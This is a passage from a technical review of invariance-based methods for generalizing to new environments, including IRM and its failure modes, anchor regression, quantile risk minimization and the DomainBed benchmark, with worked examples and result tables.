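A guarantee therefore needs an assumption connecting the training environments to the others. Kamath and colleagues describe each environment by a parameter θ and assume finitely many possible inputs and labels. If the probability of each combination is an analytic function of θ, then a representation that is invariant in two environments is invariant in all of them, for almost any choice of the two. The behavior of an analytic function, such as a polynomial, in a small region determines its behavior everywhere. Continuity alone is not enough, because the probabilities could vary in one way over the training range and in another way beyond it. In one of their examples, even infinitely many training environments from a quarter of the range are not enough to identify which rules are invariant over the whole range.

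### What the gradient penalty misses

That guarantee for two environments applies to exact IRM, whereas IRMv1 only checks whether multiplying all predictions by the same factor would lower the error in some environment. Kamath and colleagues study a simplified version of Colored MNIST to see what this check can miss. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A shape bit X1 differs from Y with probability α, and a color bit X2 differs from Y with probability β. Only β changes between environments.

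In their example, α is 0.1, β is 0.2 and 0.25 in the two training environments, and β is 0.9 in the test environment. The loss is half the squared error. The linear version of IRM in the table enforces the common-factor condition exactly, which corresponds to IRMv1 with an infinitely large penalty weight.

| Rule | Prediction when both bits are +1 | Prediction when shape is +1 and color is −1 | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 (test) |
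|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear version of IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Exact IRM ignores color, as it should. The linear version relies on color even more than ordinary training does and has a higher test loss. All three trained rules have the same sign as the shape bit, so they give the same yes-or-no answers, which are right 90% of the time. Their confidence differs, and the linear version is overconfident when a misleading color agrees with a wrong shape.

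The linear version passes the check because its errors cancel. At β = 0.2, the average label is 0.946 when both bits are +1 and 0.385 when only shape is. The rule predicts 0.956 and 0.294, so it is slightly overconfident when the bits agree and underconfident when they disagree. Multiplying both predictions by the same factor cannot improve both. The errors also cancel at β = 0.25. Exact IRM would reject the rule, because the average label when only shape is +1 is 0.385 in one environment and 0.5 in the other.

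More environments of this kind don't help. Write a for the prediction when both bits are +1 and b for the prediction when shape is +1 and color is −1, and suppose that the rule reverses its prediction when both bits flip. The common-factor condition at α = 0.1 is then

(0.9 − 0.8β) · a² + (0.1 + 0.8β) · b² = (0.9 − β) · a + (β − 0.1) · b

Since β enters only linearly, any two environments fix the solutions, and a third adds no further constraint. There are exactly four:

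- a = b = 0, which always predicts zero.
- a = b = 0.8, which is the right rule.
- a = 0.956 and b = 0.294, which uses color.
- a = 0.294 and b = 0.956, which uses color mainly in the opposite direction.

IRM's linear version picks whichever rule has the lowest training loss. It picks the color rule in the third line if β averages less than about 0.28, and the correct rule if β averages between 0.29 and 0.71.

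The same calculation for other values of α shows that the two solutions that depend on color exist only if α is below about 0.146. Colored MNIST flips 25% of the labels, so the problem didn't appear there. Its only symmetric solutions are the right rule and the one that always predicts zero.

Kamath and colleagues then trained neural networks on Colored MNIST images with α = 0.1. IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ordinary training, so it lost the advantage it had on the original task. Its disadvantage was clearer with a network that processed the gray image and the color separately. They also found a similar failure in the two-bit model with the logistic loss, which classifiers commonly use.

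### More than one invariant rule

Even exact IRM can select a rule that does badly in other environments. In another example from the same paper, X1 takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and X2 takes them with probabilities 1/3 − θ, 1/3 + 2θ and 1/3 − θ, where θ varies between environments within the range −1/6 to 1/3. The average of Y is always 0.3 · X1 given X1 alone and 0.3 · X2 given X2 alone. The relation between Y and both inputs together changes between environments, so an invariant rule can use only one of them.

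The rule based on X1 has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the rule based on X2 has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09 · θ. IRM therefore selects X2 if θ is negative in all the training environments. As θ approaches 1/3, X2 is almost always zero and carries almost no information about Y. The X2 rule is still the best one for that input, but its loss approaches 0.5, the same as always guessing zero.

Requiring the features and the label to have the same joint distribution in every environment would select X1 here. Kamath and colleagues consider this too strict in general, because no informative rule could satisfy it if the label were more common in some environments than in others. The right requirement depends on what else is known about the environments.

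### Finite data

Sampling error makes the relation between features and labels differ across environments, even when the underlying relation is identical. Kamath and colleagues give an example with three two-bit environments in which α is 0.25 and β is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The linear version of IRM finds the right rule. They then change α to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251, and make similar changes to β. The only rule that now satisfies the condition in all three environments always predicts zero. An error of 0.005 in α is typical of a sample of about 7,500 examples.

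This conflicts with the river example, where IRMv1 needed an enormous penalty weight to remove the gauge. With a fixed dataset, a large enough weight also removes the useful features. Kamath and colleagues suggest increasing the weight with the amount of data, but they do not specify the rate.

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, calculated how much data IRM needs if it tolerates a penalty of up to ε. Their answer depends on the type of shift. Under covariate shift, ordinary training and IRM both reach the right rule. A number of examples that is enough for ordinary training is

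(8L² / ν²) · log(2|H| / δ)

where L bounds the loss, ν is the acceptable excess error, |H| is the number of candidate models, and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. For a large set of models, IRM's requirement has 4|H| in place of 2|H|. With a million candidates and δ = 5%, that is 4% more data, so there is no clear winner.

If the inputs include effects of the target, or if hidden causes affect both, ordinary training converges to the wrong rule however much data it has. IRM gets close to the right one with

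(16L′⁴ / ε²) · log(2|H| / δ)

examples, where L′ bounds the slope of the loss that the penalty uses. The distance from the right rule is at most proportional to √ε, so halving the guaranteed distance takes a sixteenfold increase in data. This result covers linear models and some polynomial ones, which makes it one of the few positive results for nonlinear relations. For polynomials of degree p with n inputs, however, the number of environments must grow like nᵖ. Twenty inputs and cubic relations would need a number of environments on the order of 8,000.

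In tests on four versions of Colored MNIST, IRM and ordinary training did about equally well when color and label were related only because of how the images were selected, which is a covariate shift. IRM did better on the other three versions, where color was an effect of the label, shared a hidden cause with it, or both. When a hidden cause was the only link, IRM's test error was 45%, only slightly better than guessing, compared with 70% for ordinary training.

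### When the invariant features settle the label

In the rain and gauge example, the gauge contains information about the river that the rain doesn't. In labeled photographs, the background often adds no information about the label once the animal's shape is known, because annotators name the animal from its shape. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues call invariant features like shape fully informative, and they show that IRM has a specific weakness in this case.

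Suppose that the label equals a shape bit, 0 or 1, and that a color bit agrees with the shape with a probability that differs between environments. Consider the rule that predicts 1 if

w₁ · shape + w₂ · color ≥ (w₁ + w₂) / 2

Any rule with w₁ > |w₂| makes no mistakes on these bits. A rule with no errors can't be improved in any environment, so all these rules are invariant, and even infinitely many environments would not distinguish them. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.9, the rule works as long as color is 0 or 1. If a new camera records a color of 3 for an image whose shape is 0, the left side is 2.7, which exceeds the threshold of 0.95, so the prediction is wrong.

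This is a failure of support overlap, since the training data contain no color of 3. Ahuja and colleagues prove that if overlap fails for the invariant features, no method can guarantee out-of-distribution performance for linear classifiers when a gap separates the two classes in training. Several boundaries fit through the gap, and the data don't show which one produced the labels, so test examples that fall between two candidate boundaries can be misclassified. Linear regression doesn't have this problem, because each observation is a noisy measurement of the line's value, and enough of them determine the slope. A class label only shows which side of the boundary the example is on.

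Their remedy adds an information bottleneck, which keeps as little information about the input as accurate prediction allows. Among the invariant predictors with low enough error, it selects the one whose representation has the lowest entropy, a measure of how much its values vary. In the example, if color agrees with shape 90% of the time, a representation that keeps both bits has an entropy of 1.47 bits, while one that keeps only shape has 1 bit. Color alone also has 1 bit, but it predicts less accurately, so the best representation is shape.

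The information bottleneck can't replace invariance, because compression can favor a feature that predicts the label well only in training. If two shape bits together determine the label, up to some noise, and a single color bit predicts it better in training, compression favors the color bit. The table shows which methods are guaranteed to work in the linear classification models when the supports of the invariant features overlap.

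| Invariant features | Support of environment-dependent features overlaps | Ordinary training | IRM | Ordinary training with bottleneck | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informative | No | fails | fails | works | works |
| Partly informative | No | fails | fails | fails | works |
| Fully informative | Yes | works | works | works | works |
| Partly informative | Yes | fails | works | fails | works |

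The guarantees for the bottleneck depend on assumptions about how the environment-dependent features arise. For instance, in the fully informative case without overlap, the environment-dependent features in the training data must be a linear function of the invariant features plus bounded noise.

In practice, Ahuja and colleagues penalize the variance of the output instead of its entropy, because entropy is difficult to minimize directly. Adding this bottleneck to IRM raised accuracy from 61.5% to 71.8% on the version of Colored MNIST with covariate shift. On the original version, where IRM already worked, accuracy barely changed, from 67.0% to 67.7%. The combined method was less reliable than the theory suggests. In a synthetic task with fully informative features, its classification error was zero with three training environments but 43% with six, while ordinary training with the bottleneck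 had an error of 2%. They attribute some of the weaker results to poor tuning, which is plausible, but a user wouldn't know the right setting without data from the new environment.

The bottleneck also speeds up the removal of the color feature. In the two-bit example with shape and color, gradient descent eventually drives the color weight to zero even in ordinary training, but very slowly. By the time training with the bottleneck has reduced the color weight to 0.1% of the shape weight, the color weight would still be at least 9% of the shape weight without it. The proof covers only this example, with the bottleneck added to ordinary training.

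### Training error close to zero

Krueger and colleagues had noticed that the IRMv1 penalty becomes very small once a network memorizes its training data. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that any model with a low enough training error pays almost no penalty. If the slope that the penalty squares is s and it changes at a rate of at most L, then some rescaling of the predictions lowers the error by at least s²/(2L). The error can't go below zero, so

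s² ≤ 2L · error

With L = 2, an error of 0.0001 means a penalty of at most 0.0004, whether the model relies on color or on shape. The problem is worse if the environments are so similar that an environment-dependent feature works well in all of them.

Yoshida and Slavakis change the penalty in two ways. They square the slope for each example before averaging, so that positive and negative slopes no longer cancel. They then borrow from risk extrapolation, either giving extra weight to the environment with the largest penalty or adding the variance of the penalties across environments.

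They tested the maximum version on a model like the river example, with five causes and five effects of the target. The two training environments differed in the amount of noise in the inputs. The table shows the average squared error in estimating the five causal coefficients, which all have a true value of 1.

| Noise levels in training | IRMv1 | New penalty, maximum version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
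| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 1.01 |

When the environments are most alike, the new method still beats IRMv1, but its error is about 1, the same as that of a rule that ignores the causes by setting all five causal coefficients to zero. On Colored MNIST, the variance version raised accuracy from 64.7% to 68.1%, and the maximum version to 66.8%.

The new penalty squares the slope for each example, so noise in the target adds to the penalty even for the right rule. These simulations avoid this weakness by keeping the noise in the target fixed. In the original river example, the penalty for predicting the river from the rain is 400 in the calm region and 1,600 in the stormy one, while the penalty for predicting it from the gauge is only 92 and 172. A strong penalty would therefore favor the gauge over the rain, as risk extrapolation does.

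### Data without environment labels

All these results assume that the learner knows which environment each example came from, but many datasets don't record this. Without environment labels, the invariant feature can be impossible to identify, even with unlimited data.

The two-bit model shows why. Suppose the pool combines equal amounts of data from two environments. The shape bit is wrong 25% of the time in both, and the color bit is wrong 20% of the time in one and 30% in the other. In the pool, each bit is wrong 25% of the time, independently of the other. Both bits are right in 56.25% of cases, only shape is wrong in 18.75%, only color is wrong in 18.75%, and both are wrong in 6.25%.

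If the roles are reversed, color is wrong 25% of the time in both environments, and shape is wrong 20% of the time in one and 30% in the other. The pooled data have exactly the same four percentages as before. Shape is the invariant feature in the first case and color in the second, but a method that uses only the pooled data must give the same answer in both. Whichever feature it relies on, it will fail in one of the two cases if the unstable feature is wrong 90% of the time in a new environment.

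Knowing when or where each example was recorded can help distinguish the stable feature from the unstable one. Researchers can use this information to split the pool, as Peters and colleagues did with pupils' distance from the nearest college. The split helps only if the unstable feature's reliability varies with time or place and the stable feature's doesn't. If neither varies, the split gives IRM no basis for discarding either feature.

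Using the label to split the data is riskier. Suppose a user puts the examples whose color matches the label in one group and the rest in another. Color is then always right in one group and always wrong in the other, while shape is wrong 25% of the time in both, so IRM keeps shape. If the user splits on shape instead, IRM keeps color. To choose between these splits, the user must already know which feature is stable.

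## What does an invariance assumption buy, and at what cost?

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) and invariant risk minimization (IRM) both search for features whose relation to the target is stable. Once the right features are known, whether from this search or from an expert, what a user can guarantee about a new environment depends on which changes the guarantee must cover. Covering more kinds of change makes the predictions worse whenever those changes don't happen.

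### The smallest worst case

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, consider a set S of inputs and make three assumptions:

1. The distribution of the target given the inputs in S is the same in every training environment.
2. It is also the same in the new environment.
3. The target is a weighted sum of the inputs in S plus noise, and the noise is independent of those inputs.

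"Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning" proves that if the target's conditional distribution given a set of inputs S stays the same, a regression on S alone has the smallest worst-case squared error. The worst case covers every distribution that satisfies this assumption, so the inputs in S can have any distribution and the other inputs can have any relation to S and the target. The target's causal parents are such a set if no intervention acts on the target, which invariant causal prediction (ICP) also assumes. Predicting from the parents is therefore the safest rule when everything except the target's mechanism may change arbitrarily.

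The proof doesn't involve causes. It also works for nonlinear relations, without the third assumption. Let f be any rule that may use all the inputs, and let Q be any distribution that satisfies the second assumption.

1. Build a distribution P in which the target and the inputs in S behave exactly as in Q, but the other inputs are independent of them.
2. P also satisfies the second assumption, because the relation between S and the target is the same as in Q.
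3. Under P the other inputs are pure noise, so f cannot have a smaller error than the conditional mean of the target given S.
4. The conditional mean has the same error under P as under Q, because it uses only S.

For every distribution in which the rule based on S does badly, there is therefore another in which f does at least as badly.

In the river example, P corresponds to a gauge that shows random numbers with the usual spread. If the river's noise has variance 10 everywhere, predicting the river's level from rain alone always has an error of 10. The rule that uses both rain and the gauge has an error of 0.91 with a working gauge and about 35.6 with the random one.

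The set of distributions the theorem covers depends on S. If only the rain differs between the training regions, rain and gauge together also satisfy the first assumption. The theorem then applies to that pair, but its worst case covers only distributions in which the river has the same relation to the pair, which excludes broken gauges. The rule for each S is optimal for its own set of distributions, and we can't learn from the theorem which set future data will come from.

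Rojas-Carulla and colleagues' method for finding S tests subsets as ICP does, but picks the passing subset with the smallest error on held-out data. When all the training environments are identical, it uses every input, whereas ICP selects none. In their simulations, it often kept inputs outside the true invariant set if no training intervention had acted on them. Keeping these extra inputs makes it a better predictor than ICP under mild changes, but the method offers no protection against kinds of change that never occurred in training.

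### The price of protection

When the gauge works, the rain rule's error is eleven times as large as it needs to be. Whether that extra error is worth accepting depends on how often gauges change. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues study this tradeoff with a model in which an effect of the target equals γ times the target plus noise, and γ is drawn at random for each environment. If γ has mean zero, the invariant rule's average error in new environments is no larger than that of a regression on the pooled data. If the mean is not zero, they prove this only when γ varies enough between environments.

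Suppose the gauge's slope in the calm region of the river example averages 1 and varies randomly between future environments. The two-input rule has a lower average error than the rain rule if the slope's standard deviation is below about 0.74. Ordinary training on many environments with different gauges would reduce the model's reliance on the gauge and move its coefficients toward those with the lowest average error. An invariant rule can beat ordinary training on average only when the training environments are few or unrepresentative.

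Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also used the yeast data from Peters and colleagues' experiment. They predicted a gene's activity in a strain that lacked another gene and was left out of the training data. In 39 problems the missing gene was a cause of the target, and ordinary regression on the pooled data did well. In 269 others the missing gene was strongly correlated with the target but not a cause. There the pooled regression did badly, and guessing the target's mean worked comparatively well. Their method gave reasonable predictions in both groups, which matters because a user wouldn't know in advance which group a problem belongs to. On a dataset of schools, however, it did no better than pooling, and they suspect the schools were too similar.

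### Anchor regression

Real shifts are rarely unlimited, so a user may want protection only against shifts up to a certain size. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) offers a method that makes the strength of protection adjustable. It uses an anchor, a variable that differs between parts of the training data and that nothing else in the model affects, such as the batch in which a laboratory processed each sample.

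The method splits a rule's prediction errors into the part that the anchor predicts and the rest. If the anchor marks batches, the first part is the average error in each batch. Writing P_A for the projection onto the anchor, the objective is

minimize over b: E[((1 − P_A)(Y − Xᵀb))²] + γ · E[(P_A(Y − Xᵀb))²]

The strength γ, which is unrelated to the slope in the previous example, sets the weight on the batch averages. With γ = 0 the method ignores differences between batches. With γ = 1 the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is ordinary least squares. As γ goes to infinity, the batch averages dominate, and the method becomes two-stage least squares, which economists use to estimate causal effects. Two-stage least squares recovers the causal coefficients if the anchor is a valid instrument, meaning that it affects the target only through the inputs and has no link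 to hidden causes.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues' example has an anchor A that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, a hidden variable H, and noise terms of variance 1:

X ← A + H + noise

Y ← X + 2H + noise

X and Y could be the activities of two genes, and H the activity of an unmeasured gene that regulates both. The causal coefficient of X is 1, but ordinary least squares gives 5/3 because a high X is also evidence of a high H.

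Now suppose that a new laboratory shifts X by t. A rule that predicts Y by b · X has an expected squared error of

(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + t² · (1 − b)²

The shift moves the average error by t · (1 − b) and leaves the variance of the error unchanged. If t² can be as large as γ, the largest mean squared error equals the anchor regression objective, which is minimized at b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ).

| Strength γ | Coefficient of X | Error with no shift | Error at t = 1 | Error at t = 3 | Error at t = 10 |
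|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 103.0 |
| 1 (ordinary least squares) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 7.2 | 47.7 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 12.2 |
| No limit (causal coefficient) | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The causal coefficient has the lowest error of the four only for shifts larger than about 3.5, which is three and a half times the size of the batch effects in training. For shifts smaller than 2, it has higher error than even ordinary least squares.

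Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this correspondence holds in any linear structural causal model with an anchor, including models with hidden variables. For every b, the objective equals the largest expected squared error over all shifts v that satisfy

v vᵀ ⪯ γ · M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ

where M records how much the anchor moves each variable, and ⪯ means that the right side minus the left side has no negative eigenvalues. The allowed shifts therefore lie in the directions in which the anchor already moves the system, and γ limits their size.

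The theorem allows the anchor to act directly on the target or on hidden variables, which would violate the assumptions of ICP. Suppose the batches in the example differ in the hidden gene H instead of X, and a new laboratory shifts H by 3. The error is then 41 for the causal coefficient, 7.2 for ordinary least squares, and about 4.8 for anchor regression with γ = 5. The causal coefficient is worse than the other two here for a shift of any size, because it protects against changes in X but doesn't use the information that X carries about H.

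If all the variables are Gaussian, anchor regression can also provide a probabilistic guarantee. Setting γ to the α-quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom minimizes the α-quantile of the expected squared error across values of the anchor. For the 95% quantile, γ is 3.84. Ordinary least squares, which is anchor regression with γ = 1, minimizes the 68% quantile, so it is already somewhat robust to the kinds of shift that occur in training.

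### Shifts in a new direction

The guarantee doesn't cover a shift in a direction in which the anchor never moved the system. Often the training data don't even determine how large the error would be after such a shift. In the gene example, suppose that the training batches differ only in X, and that a new laboratory shifts the hidden gene by three of its standard deviations. Consider two possible versions of the system, in which H has variance 1:

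- X ← A + H + noise with variance 1, and Y ← X + 2H + noise with variance 1.
- X ← A + (4/3)H + noise with variance 2/9, and Y ← X + (3/2)H + noise with variance 11/4.

Both versions give A, X and Y the same joint distribution when H and the noise terms are Gaussian, so no amount of training data can distinguish them. But after the shift in H, the ordinary least squares rule has an error of 19.2 in the first version and 6.6 in the second. Across all versions of this form that fit the training data, its error ranges from 5.2 to 27.4. The error is partly identified, meaning that the data limit it to a range but don't determine its exact value.

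A user can still choose the rule with the smallest worst-case error over that range. The causal coefficient is a bad choice because its error could be anywhere from 23 to 50, whereas a coefficient of about 2.58 keeps the error below 9.8 in every version of the system that fits the data. This calculation assumes a linear system with a single hidden variable, a causal coefficient the user already knows, and a known limit on the shift. None of these assumptions follows from the invariance of the target's mechanism. With several hidden variables or nonlinear equations, the range could be wider.

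### Outside the observed range

Even if a mechanism is invariant, its behaviour may be unknown in conditions outside the training data. Suppose a river's level depends on rainfall in the same way everywhere, but no training region ever received more than 100 millimetres in a day. In heavier rain, the river might keep rising, or it might spill over its banks and level off, and both curves fit the training data equally well. Invariance guarantees that a new region has the same curve as the training regions, but it doesn't determine the shape of that curve above 100 millimetres.

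Rojas-Carulla and colleagues' nonlinear theorem has the same gap. Its optimal rule is the conditional mean of the target given S, which we can estimate from data only at values of S that occur in training. Their linear assumption avoids the problem, because a line fitted to one range of rainfall also gives predictions outside it. Those predictions are only as reliable as the linearity assumption, which we can test with the training data only inside the observed range.

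Weaker assumptions about a curve's shape give weaker guarantees. Suppose a river stands at 2 metres after 100 millimetres of rain, and a hydrologist knows that each further millimetre raises it by between 0 and 3 centimetres. After 150 millimetres the level is between 2 and 3.5 metres. Guessing 2.75 metres gives the smallest worst-case error, 75 centimetres. At 200 millimetres the smallest worst-case error doubles to 1.5 metres. Data from more regions with the same curve wouldn't reduce these worst-case errors unless some of those regions had more than 100 millimetres of rain.

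A representation can also meet IRM's definition of invariance even when no relation is stable. If it gives the photographs from two countries completely different feature values, a single classifier can be the best one in both countries.

### Guarantees over a population of environments

Another approach replaces the assumption about mechanisms with one about how environments arise. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, assume that the training environments and the new one are independent draws from the same population, such as all hospitals in a country. Each rule then has a distribution of errors over that population. Instead of the average or the maximum, they minimize a quantile:

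minimize over f and t: t

subject to: the probability that f has an expected error of at most t in a random environment is at least α

With α = 0.9, the rule has an error of at most t in at least 90% of environments. With α = 1, this is the worst-case problem, except that it ignores environments with probability zero.

The population of environments is usually unknown, so Eastwood and colleagues estimate the distribution of errors from the training environments and smooth it so that it extends beyond the largest error observed. They prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one, for all candidate rules at once, as the number of environments and the amount of data in each grow. The proof makes no assumption about the type of shift, so the target's mechanism may change as well.

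The number of environments limits this kind of guarantee. Suppose a user fixes a rule and then measures its error in m new environments drawn from the population. By symmetry, the chance that the rule's error in the next environment is higher than in all m of them is at most 1/(m + 1). With two environments, that chance can be as high as one in three, and guaranteeing that it is at most 5% takes 19 environments.

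As α approaches 1, the method converges to a rule with equal error in every environment. Eastwood and colleagues prove that in a linear model this rule is the causal predictor if the noise in the target is constant and the environments differ enough. When the noise changes, the method has the same weakness as risk extrapolation.

They tested the method on photographs of 182 animal species from 243 training cameras and 48 new ones. The table shows the loss on the new cameras, and a lower loss is better.

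| Training method | Average | Median camera | 90% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| IRM | 1.53 | 1.24 | 2.36 | 7.46 |
| Quantile method, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| Quantile method, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile method, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

The method did better than ordinary training on every measure in the table, including the average, which ordinary training is supposed to minimize. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be too few to represent the population, or that the new cameras may not be random draws from it. The second explanation would mean that the guarantee's main assumption fails on this dataset. The worst-camera results depend on a single location, so they are imprecise.

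Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that environments are rarely independent draws, since hospitals, for example, share funders and service providers. They propose choosing 100 US hospitals at random, collecting labelled data from them, and deploying the model in all US hospitals. Random selection would make the independence assumption true by design for the hospitals that exist at the time. It would not cover a hospital that opens later, or a change that affects every hospital at once, such as a new type of scanner.

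### Choosing inputs after seeing the new environment

All these methods choose a rule before anyone has seen the new environment. In practice, the user often has inputs from the new environment but no labels. Zuo and Wang use these inputs to decide whether to rely on environment-dependent features. Their method, environment-adaptive covariate selection, works as follows:

1. Fit one predictor for each of several subsets of the inputs, using the pooled training data.
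2. Summarize the inputs of each training environment, for example by their means, standard deviations and correlations.
3. Measure each predictor's error in each training environment.
4. Train a selector that takes the summary and chooses the predictor with the lowest error, or an average of several predictors.
5. In the new environment, compute the summary from the unlabelled inputs and apply the selector.

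In the example of a target with an observed cause C and a hidden cause U, whether including the proxy X helps depends on how noisy X has become. With the coefficients from unperturbed data, and with U at its usual average, including X lowers the error as long as the variance of X exceeds the variance of C by less than 4. This difference is usually 2, and a user can compute it without labels.

Choosing a rule from the inputs alone works only if different shifts change the input distribution differently. If extra noise of variance 16 enters X, the rule that uses only C is better, with an error of 2 against 5.5. If the same noise enters U instead, the rule that also uses X is better, with an error of 5.5 against 18. The inputs C and X have the same distribution in both cases, so any method that uses only the inputs will pick the same rule in both and be wrong in one. Zuo and Wang point out that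 only outside knowledge of which changes can occur would settle the choice.

They also prove a bound on how much the selector's error can exceed that of the best selector of its type. The bound requires environments to be independent draws from one population, as Eastwood and colleagues also assume, but it doesn't require knowing which inputs are causes.

They tested the method on two datasets. The first contains 17,379 hourly records of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. Its inputs are four weather variables, and each of 730 days is an environment. The second contains census records from 2018. The task is to predict the logarithm of a person's income, and each of 51 states and territories is an environment. In the table, the contextual predictor is a linear model whose coefficients can all vary with the summary of the inputs, and the lasso is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients.

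| Method | Squared error, bike rentals | Squared error, income |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Lasso | 35.09 | 0.6168 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 | 0.6153 |
| ICP | 47.44 | not feasible |
| Adaptive selection | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Contextual predictor | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

Adaptive selection lowered the error by about 4% on bike rentals compared with ordinary least squares, and by 0.4% on income, which is small compared with the variation between test folds. ICP found no invariant subset of the weather variables in any fold, so it always predicted the average. The strength selected for anchor regression was 1 in every fold of the bike data, which makes the method equivalent to ordinary least squares. Extra robustness therefore did not improve predictions on held-out days within the training data.

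The contextual predictor was best on both datasets, but it can fail badly when a new environment is unusual. When Zuo and Wang replaced the learned summary of the income data with a fixed one, its error rose to 1.18, mostly because of Alaska, where the error was 24.11. In Alaska, adaptive selection had an error of 0.89 and ordinary least squares had an error of 0.78. The contextual predictor has to extrapolate its coefficients when a summary falls outside the training range, while adaptive selection only chooses among or averages existing predictors.

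A simulation showed the same trade-off. When the training environments contained shifts as strong as those in the test, the contextual predictor had an error of 1.81 and adaptive selection had an error of 2.11. When the training environments contained no shifts, the contextual predictor's error rose to 3.45 and adaptive selection's rose to 2.42. Adaptive selection also can't learn when to drop a proxy if the proxy was reliable in every training environment.

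### Which assumptions can be tested

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues make three assumptions. The first is that the relation between S and the target is the same in every training environment, which users can test with the training data. The second is that this relation is also the same in the new environment, which users can't test without labels from that environment. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that no useful claim about an unseen environment is possible without an assumption of this kind. The other guarantees also combine a part users can check with a part they have to assume.

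| Assumption | What training data can show | What the user has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Stable relation between S and the target | Whether it differs between training environments | That it holds in the new environment |
| Linear relation | Whether a line fits within the observed range | That the line continues outside it |
| Bounded shifts, for anchor regression | Which directions the anchor moves, and how far | That new shifts have those directions and stay within the chosen strength |
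| Environments drawn from one population | Some kinds of dependence between the recorded environments | That the new environment comes from the same population |
| Informative summaries, for adaptive selection | Whether summaries predicted the best subset in training | That no new shift leaves a misleading trace |

Even the testable parts of an invariance assumption need careful checking. A test with little data will often miss a real difference between environments, and a representation that is useless for prediction can pass. Tang and Liu (2024), in *CRIC*, propose a score computed by reweighting one environment's inputs to match another's and comparing the average predictions. The score is 0 for a perfectly invariant representation and 1 for ordinary training. Because a representation that always outputs zero also scores 0, they recommend weighing the score against accuracy.

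Anchor regression allows a more informative check, which is whether the solutions for γ = 0 and for unlimited γ agree. If they do, all the solutions in between agree too. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, this agreement implies that no hidden variable affects both the inputs and the target, and that the coefficients are causal effects. In the gene example the two solutions are 2 and 1, so the check correctly fails. The further conditions include that the anchor affects every input and that effects don't exactly cancel, which the data can't fully confirm.

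Unlabelled inputs from the new environment can show that something has changed, but often not what. When the engineer reverses the river gauge, the correlation between rain and gauge changes from 0.69 to −0.69, which a few dozen readings would reveal. But the same correlation would appear if the gauge were unchanged and the river now fell when it rained, for instance because operators open a sluice before storms. If the gauge is reversed, the rain rule has an error of 10 and the two-input rule 70.3. If the river's response to rain is reversed, the errors are 50 and about 1.2. The rain and gauge readings have the same distribution in both cases, so the choice between the two rules depends on whether the user believes the river's mechanism has stayed the same.

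## Do invariance methods beat ordinary training on real data?

Invariance methods have not beaten ordinary training on the most widely used benchmarks. Researchers first found this on image datasets in 2020, and later on health, census and survey records. These results don't refute the theorems, which assume conditions that real datasets may not meet. Researchers disagree about which condition fails. The methods may not find the causal features, those features may predict too little, their relation to the target may change, or the new environments may differ too mildly for protection to outweigh its drawbacks.

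### The DomainBed comparison

By 2020, researchers had published scores for more than thirty methods for transfer to new environments, but the scores were hard to compare because they came from different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had also worked on the original invariant risk minimization (IRM) paper, so they had no obvious reason to make IRM look bad.

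DomainBed has seven image datasets, each containing several environments, also called domains. Two of the datasets are variants of the MNIST digits, one with misleading colors and one with rotated digits. Terra Incognita uses the wildlife-camera photographs of Beery and colleagues. In PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, the environments are styles of picture, such as photographs and drawings, and in VLCS they are separate photo collections. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one environment at a time, trained on the others, and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They compared ordinary training with eight other methods, including IRM.

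They tried 20 random settings for each method and hidden environment and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. For the photographs and drawings, they fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, on randomly cropped, flipped and recolored images.

With 20 trained models per method, someone has to choose which one to report. This is harder than in ordinary machine learning, because nobody has data from the new environment to choose with. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested three rules:

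- **Training environments:** Set aside a fifth of the data from each training environment and pick the model with the highest accuracy on it. This assumes that the new environment resembles the training ones.
- **Leave one out:** Train with one of the training environments held out, measure accuracy there, and repeat for each of them. Pick the settings with the best average and retrain on all the training environments. This assumes that the training and test environments come from the same population.
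- **Test environment:** Pick the model with the highest accuracy on data from the hidden environment. A real user couldn't do this, so it serves only as a reference point, and they allowed each method just 20 looks at that data.

The table shows average accuracy on hidden environments, in percent.

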